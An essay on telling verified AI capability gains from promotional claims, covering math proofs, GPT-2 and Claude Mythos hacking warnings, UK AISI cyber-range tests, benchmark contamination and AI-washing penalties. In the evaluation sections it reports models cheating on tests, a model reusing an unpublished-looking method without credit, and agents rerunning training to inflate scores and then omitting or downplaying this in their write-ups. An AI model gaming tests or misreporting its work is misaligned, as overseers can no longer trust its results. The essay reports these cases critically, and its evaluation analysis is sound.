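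Journalists remembered the error. In May 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* brought it up under the heading "Why this claim faces scrutiny", and Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* also mentioned it. But both reported the new result as a solution in their headlines. The press stayed cautious longer about Navier–Stokes. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR was still writing that OpenAI had "apparently" solved the problem, while reporting that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. NPR's doubts were about readability and credit, not Weil's old post.

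The error may have caused a delay that the public could not see. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* described OpenAI as seeming more careful in May than it had been the year before, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* contrasted the outside reviews with the company's "earlier missteps". If the embarrassment of 2025 led OpenAI to consult the nine mathematicians first, it delayed the announcement while they checked the proof. Readers benefited because they got a shorter and clearer version on the first day.

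Formal recognition is much slower, for reasons unrelated to AI's reputation. According to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved in late November because its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it considers a prize.

Mathematicians did not need to trust OpenAI because they could check the proofs themselves. Most of Olson's readers could not read a proof and had to rely on somebody's account of one. AI solved minor problems less than three months after the October blunder and an important one after seven, so anyone who had concluded from the blunder that AI could not do original mathematics was soon out of date. Nobody has measured how many people held on to that conclusion, or for how long. Noga Alon of Princeton, one of the nine reviewers in May, had solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his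 career but has stopped trying to solve any more. "Once AI started to solve them," he told Quanta, "there is no point anymore."

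## Hacking ability: company warnings, suspicion of marketing and independent tests

When a developer says that its AI is too good at hacking to release safely, most people can't test the claim and have to trust the company. The warning also advertises the product. Anthropic gave such a warning in April 2026, and critics recalled that OpenAI had said something similar about a prose-writing program seven years earlier.

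### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing messages. The company held back the full model and released a version less than a tenth of the size.

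OpenAI was more modest in this post than people now remember. It called the decision an experiment, was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and said other researchers could build the same thing. It also said that GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The phrase "too dangerous" is not in the post. It appeared in a Wired headline that the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton cited in an essay carried by Zeus News. But OpenAI had courted the coverage. The Next Web quotes the researcher Matt Gardner complaining that journalists got early access to the results while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

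Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for publicity. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported that some accused the company of a media stunt. François Chollet, who created a popular deep-learning library, was among those who called it fear-mongering, VentureBeat reported. Lipton thought OpenAI might be both sincerely worried and seeking attention. He mainly objected that GPT-2 was ordinary research, which any of dozens of laboratories might match within a month or two, so withholding it achieved nothing. People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, because they wanted norms for publishing risky research even if this model was not especially risky.

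Lipton was broadly right about how easy GPT-2 was to copy. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, which summarises OpenAI's report on the release (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*), OpenAI knew by August of five other groups that had replicated the full model. The company reported finding no malicious use of the versions then available. In November it released the full model and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not found anyone doing so and conceded that it could not know about every threat.

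OpenAI reported finding no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model in November 2019. This is weaker evidence against the original fears than it seems, because until then the public had only smaller versions, the largest about half the size of the model OpenAI had worried about most. The press exaggerated the danger, and OpenAI had a poor case for secrecy when others could build the model themselves, but the full model was public for too little of 2019 to show much about whether it would be harmful.

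### The reception of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Trent's *Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the company as saying that the model's "large increase in capabilities" led it to decide against general release. Anthropic worried that the model was too good at finding and exploiting serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers. It offered the model only through Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure critical software, to which it committed more than $100 million.

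Within a day, a user called surprisetalk (2026) posted Slate's 2019 article *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* on the technology forum Hacker News. One commenter put GPT-2 first in a list of OpenAI's exaggerations and was tired of hearing such claims. The same person "really" loved using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so it is evidently possible to distrust an AI company's announcements and still like its products.

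Marcus used this comparison to criticize Anthropic in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He pointed out that three people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, had gone on to Anthropic, and accused them of repeating the same "Scare, hype, release" routine for seven years. He is right that they went on to Anthropic, but such a routine would at most make their warnings uninformative. It would not be evidence that the model is harmless.

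People writing about security had other reasons for suspicion. Trent asked in a subtitle whether the announcement was "carefully crafted hype", and described claims that a model is too dangerous to release as "catnip" for the technology press. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, a post for Airbus's security business, urged security architects to "look past the marketing". He cited earlier machine-learning products for security, which had also begun with enthusiasm and ended in a "sobering reality check". He was criticising the promise that AI would defend networks, and someone can doubt that promise and still believe that AI can attack them.

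The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. It said the industry had been dismissive in 2019, but this time there was "real evidence on the table", namely thousands of flaws the model had found. Most outsiders could not examine that evidence in April, however, because few people had access to the model and publishing unfixed flaws would have been reckless.

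A more technical objection was that Mythos Preview was not so special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. This undermines any claim that only Anthropic had such a model, but it is also more worrying, because two companies have one.

### The UK institute's tests

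The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models but does not sell them. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and records whether a model can take them over from start to finish.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
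| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

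The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of a separate set of expert-level exercises. No model had solved any of these before April 2025. So Anthropic had a real advance to report. But the network was small and weakly secured, AISI gave the model access to it at the start, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

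In May AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had in April, which supports the sceptics who said that Anthropic was not far ahead. The newer Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten, but with so few attempts the difference could be luck.

AISI built the Zero Energy range to address the limits of its earlier tests. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but the designers of Zero Energy planted no such path and followed many of the usual recommendations for defence. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that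 GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded less than 78 percent of the time would have under a 5 percent chance of achieving them. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little less certain because it excludes unfinished runs.

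AISI attached three important conditions to the result:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute says that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use.
- Nobody was actively defending the network. In a real company, staff might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and shut it out.
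- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

These conditions made the attack easier, so the result doesn't show how likely an AI is to break into a company's network. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, presumably with the same advantages, so the newer models must have been much better at the task.

Irregular, another outside tester, found a similar improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

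OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached this level. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second standard, and Irregular's "Elite" results are a reason to doubt that the models meet the first.

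### Flaws, fixes and attacks

Outside the tests, the predicted wave of attacks was slow to appear. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In early November, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. He pointed out that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

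This gap is a good argument against measuring danger by the number of flaws, because a flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it. It is much weaker evidence about what the models could do, since an attack requires motive as well as ability. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had even reached real systems during security tests, though mostly by basic means.

Three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and many relied on cheap open models. Critics can therefore no longer say that the attacks never came, but they can still say that these attacks owed little to the kind of model Anthropic had withheld, and that keeping one model private does little to protect an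 organisation that neglects basic security.

### Which suspicions held up

AISI's first report was enough to show that the hacking ability was real, so anyone who thought in April that it was invented was wrong. Until December, it was still reasonable to accept that report but expect AI to fail against better defences. On the day AISI published its results on Zero Energy, the NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

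Anthropic's next steps only partly fit Marcus's "scare, hype, release." In June, two months after the warning, the company released Claude Mythos 5 and a public version called Claude Fable 5. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity requests or passes them to a less capable model. Anthropic restricted the ability it had warned about while selling the others, as a company would if it believed its own warning.

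Anthropic's motives are still open to suspicion, because no test of a model can show why a company announced it so dramatically. Lipton's view of OpenAI in 2019, that the fear and the publicity could both be real, applies equally to Anthropic. Anthropic's lead over its rivals also remains in doubt, but neither concern is a reason to dismiss the hacking ability.

### When a warning prevents what it predicts

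A warning about software flaws can lead people to fix them and so prevent attacks, which makes the warning look like a false alarm even though it worked. People can check afterwards whether a tornado warning was right, because taking shelter does not stop the tornado.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound warning means a 40 percent chance of a wave of attacks if nobody acts and a 10 percent chance if people fix their systems. If the warning is exaggerated, the chance is 5 percent either way. Someone who starts out thinking the warning is equally likely to be sound or exaggerated should be 39 percent confident that it is sound after a quiet year in which nobody acted. If people did fix their systems, that confidence should fall only to 49 percent, so the quiet year is almost no evidence that the warning was exaggerated.

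The quiet months after April 2026 were of this second sort, because software makers were patching at record rates. GPT-2 is a less clear case. OpenAI's delay may have prevented some misuse, but other groups had copied the full model by August 2019, and there was still no known misuse after that.

This reasoning can also excuse companies that don't deserve it, because any company can issue a frightening warning and take credit when nothing happens. One check is to look at organisations that ignored the warning. If attackers leave them alone too, the precautions probably didn't keep everyone else safe. Another is to test the ability directly, as AISI did, because whether a model can break into Zero Energy doesn't depend on how many real companies patch their software.

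## How to separate a verified capability gain from a promotional claim

Few people who read an AI announcement can test the system the way the UK institute did. They usually have a press release, a chart and some news coverage. Six questions help to decide how much of it to believe:

1. What exactly is the claim?
2. Can an outsider check it?
3. Could the answers have been in the training data?
4. How much did people help, and how many attempts did it take, at what cost?
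5. What is the comparison?
6. Does the result carry over to real work?

### What exactly is the claim?

In October 2026 Google reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

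The two statements can both be true, because the first was about how fast progress was going and the second was about what was causing it. Suppose people contribute ten units of progress one year, and the next year they contribute six and AI contributes four. Progress has not sped up, yet AI now accounts for 40 percent of it. Kavukcuoglu may also have been exaggerating, or something may have changed in six weeks. The October report deserves more weight because it came with figures, whereas "a major factor" could mean almost any share.

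Google also had an interest in finding that its Gemini 4 Argon model does not speed up AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model's official description lists two warning levels, for automating AI research and for accelerating it, as "not reached". Reaching either level would commit Google to considering further safeguards.

### Can an outsider check it?

An outside check is valuable because a false claim would probably fail it. The best checks are ones anybody can repeat, as with the machine-checked proofs of 2026. More often, an outside group gets access to a model on the company's terms.

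METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the summary. Readers should therefore be cautious about drawing conclusions from what the summary omits, but they can take its criticism seriously because OpenAI approved its publication despite having reason to object.

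METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks an AI can complete, depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. A reader who saw only one figure would not have known that it partly reflected a decision about cheating.

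### Could the answers have been in the training data?

A model trained on a test's answers can score well from memory. SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed to this. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", it consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Anyone, including a company collecting training data, can read the fixes those projects adopted.

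OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark, in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another test.

The benchmark also had a fault that made models look worse. Over six months the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, which looked like a slowdown. OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, about 27.6 percent of the total, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If a model could never pass those problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent. The best models would then have gone from nine points below the maximum to three, closing about two-thirds of the gap. The flattening scores were partly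 a result of the faulty tests, which makes them weaker evidence of a plateau.

A score well above 84 percent would not have been good news either, because a model might pass a faulty test by remembering the exact fix the test was written for.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment designed to keep agents from recalling a known answer. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for training AI models, then compared their methods with SDPO, which people had published in a recent paper. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper or had internet access, and neither came close to matching SDPO.

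OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra then got the highest score, but Owen and Bye concluded that the score came mostly from memory. Astra's training data probably included the paper. It searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO", and its own method was a partial copy that did not mention the original. A reader comparing only the scores would have thought that AI had become much better at inventing methods.

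### How much help, and how many attempts?

AI researchers often report pass@k, which RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* defines as the probability that at least one of *k* attempts solves the problem. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Even a weak system can do well if *k* is large, as it can in a demonstration video after repeated takes, so a score means little without the number of attempts.

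Needing many attempts isn't a problem when the good one can be picked out automatically. OpenAI could use thousands of agents on a proof because a computer can recognise a correct proof. With a legal brief, a person has to read every attempt, which may take more work than writing one.

Repeated attempts are more misleading when the result is a noisy score. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and chance typically moves the score by two points from one run to the next. The best of ten runs will, on average, be about three points above the true score. Both models in Epoch's experiment did something like this. Owen and Bye found that the models had repeated nearly identical training runs, despite acknowledging in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its final write-up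 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own at all. Once Epoch excluded the gains from the reruns, Fable 5's claimed improvement disappeared.

Human help can inflate a result, as the hints given to the model for Google's 2023 Gemini video did. A useful description of a test therefore includes what people did before, during and after the run.

### What is the comparison?

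On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the gain from SDPO in Epoch's experiment. But it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the two methods after similar training times and excluded the effect of the reruns, Sol's share fell to 15 percent. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

A fair comparison gives both sides the same time, money and information. It also tests a system against the best available alternative, since almost any system looks impressive next to a weak one. Epoch used a strong existing method as its starting point, which is one reason the agents did so badly.

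### Does the result carry over to real work?

Benchmarks mostly use tasks with clear instructions and answers a computer can mark, whereas in real work somebody has to accept the result.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work was at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Models at that time could solve about three-quarters of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, so high benchmark scores were a poor guide to whether AI could do a freelancer's job.

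Thirteen months later, the same test showed rapid progress. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic published these scores to promote a product, but other people had designed the index, and its first result had embarrassed the whole industry, so there is little reason to think it was built to flatter AI. Even at 41.3 percent, a client who hired Fable 5.2 for all these projects would have got worse work than a professional's in most of them.

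FrontierCode applies a similar standard to programming. It tests whether the maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes go into it, would merge the AI's change. They might reject one that passes every automatic test, for instance if the AI fixed a bug by copying a long function into three places. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests that the AI cannot see with the maintainers' criteria, such as whether a change breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions.

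Cognition released version 2.0 in late October 2026. The next month, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison, so even the top model failed about half the tasks by the maintainers' standard. Cognition also sells the programming agent Devin and exaggerated its abilities in 2024, but given this result, the test seems unlikely to exaggerate what AI can do.

Neither test covers a whole job. In Hong's tests, the models that fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee included the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capability. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar gap. Agents are making progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but much of AI research can't be verified that easily. In the two cases studied, agents did all the engineering for an unpublished research project, and the original researchers rejected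 both results.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, called ART, consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became the basis of gene editing.

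Anthropic claimed that the viral DNA pattern exists, that nobody had noticed it, and that Claude found it mostly by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that it could turn out to be a new way of editing genes, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). The evidence so far supports the pattern's existence much better than it supports Amodei's suggestion. Constantin reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) that the virus copies the repeats into distinct short pieces of RNA, which at one point made up as much as 8 percent of all the RNA from one virus. That suggests the repeats do something, but Anthropic had not shown that the enzyme was active, let alone that it edits genes.

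Outside biologists can check the pattern, because it is in the DNA. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Outsiders can't as easily check how independently Claude worked, because that depends on what happened inside Anthropic.

The question about training data became a public dispute. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so only its combination with the repeats and the partner gene could be new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding" and that he had kept drafts of it in a private Claude account. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and said he could not prove it had used his work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied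 training Claude on users' conversations and said its biologists could not read them.

No outsider can yet compare the two sets of research. If Mestre was first, the discovery was not new, but Claude could still have made it independently. His complaint also makes it more likely that the pattern is real, because he says he found it too.

Anthropic was fairly open about the number of attempts. Constantin reports that the team gave Claude one brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein groups for new systems involving this type of enzyme. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They scored 3,564 candidates and wrote 19 reports for people to read. ART came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading raw DNA noticed the repeats "by eye", counted them and searched the literature. The search was therefore autonomous, but people chose the subject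 and the database beforehand, and read the reports and ran the laboratory experiments afterwards.

Mestre thought the search relied on more human guidance and prior knowledge than Anthropic implied. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts" and pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their experience could have shaped the brief, but a one-line brief can't have specified which of thousands of candidates the agents should look at.

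The comparison is the weakest part of the case. To judge how much Claude added, we would want to know what specialists with ordinary software would have found in the same database, and how long they would have taken. Mestre's work suggests they could have found ART, though he used Claude extensively himself, and his work does not show that they could have found it in a day.

The biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed this criticism. The article itself acknowledged that cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few is legitimate science, and that it is notable for a general-purpose chatbot to do it. It criticized the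 argument over whether Claude made "a discovery" for leaving only two verdicts, breakthrough or bust.

AI agents surveyed a huge database in under a day and picked out something that leading specialists want to study. That is a real capability gain, but whether the finding was new is disputed, and Amodei's suggestion about gene editing was speculation.

### Should people treat every company release as advertising?

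Readers can reasonably start by treating a company's announcement as an advertisement, since the company chooses which results to publish and when, and can leave out the failures. But an advertisement can still contain facts that other people can check, such as a car's fuel use, which a buyer can measure.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) is promotional, but a reader who dismissed it for that reason would miss the results it reports. It says that Claude designed small proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14, a task that usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. Depending on the setup, 22 to 35 percent of the individual designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic calls typical.

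The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins Claude designed. Marketing can't change whether a protein sticks to its target. The comparison with people is less certain. Some targets came from design contests, and pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* notes that Claude had access to the entries in four of six contests, though it was instructed not to start from existing designs. That access is a reason to doubt that Claude beat the human contestants fairly, but it hardly weakens the evidence that the designs work.

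A company's motive for making a claim matters most when nobody else can check it, as with how much of the company's code AI writes, and matters very little once outsiders have run a good test.

### Penalties for false claims

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first AI-washing settlements, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had falsely said that it used AI to analyse its clients' data and choose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

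Later cases involved hidden human labour. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders, had misled people about how much human help the system needed. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said people completed them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero.

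The same month, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The commission said that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general writing, little better than chance.

Penalties like these can make honest announcements more believable. The habitual exaggerator described earlier announced 60 percent of the abilities it lacked, so an announcement raised a listener's estimate of the chance that the ability was real only from 30 to 39 percent. If fear of punishment cut the false announcements to 20 percent, an announcement would raise the estimate to 66 percent. Fines of a few hundred thousand dollars probably don't deter a large company that much, though a criminal charge might.

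All these cases concerned statements about what a product already did. A failed prediction is much harder to punish, because a founder who sincerely expected AGI in 2025 was wrong but didn't lie. In shareholder lawsuits, US law also protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings. So the law offers little protection against failed predictions, which are the overpromises people remember best.

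### How to make a promise that people can believe

A promoter who wants people to believe a forecast can help them hold the company to it by stating a date, a probability and a test, then publishing a score afterwards. FutureSearch gives the first three when it forecasts a roughly 30 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report by late 2027 that it has crossed one of its thresholds for AI research. Waymo's target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026 has a date and a test but no probability. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code had a date but no clear test.

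A better promise might read like this:

> We think there is a 70 percent chance that, by 30 June 2027, a model we sell to the public will score at least 60 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The people who run the index will grade one attempt per project. We will publish the score in July, whatever it is.

Tests can become unreliable, as SWE-bench Verified did, so the company should also name someone to choose a replacement if that happens before the deadline. Otherwise it could blame the test for a missed target, or take credit for a score that came from leaked answers.

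A single promise made with 70 percent confidence proves little, since a company should expect to miss three in ten of them. A series of promises is more informative. If the 70 percent figure were accurate and the outcomes independent, the company would have only about a 1 percent chance of keeping three or fewer promises out of ten. A company with that record would have overstated its confidence, and anyone could estimate roughly how much to discount its next promise.
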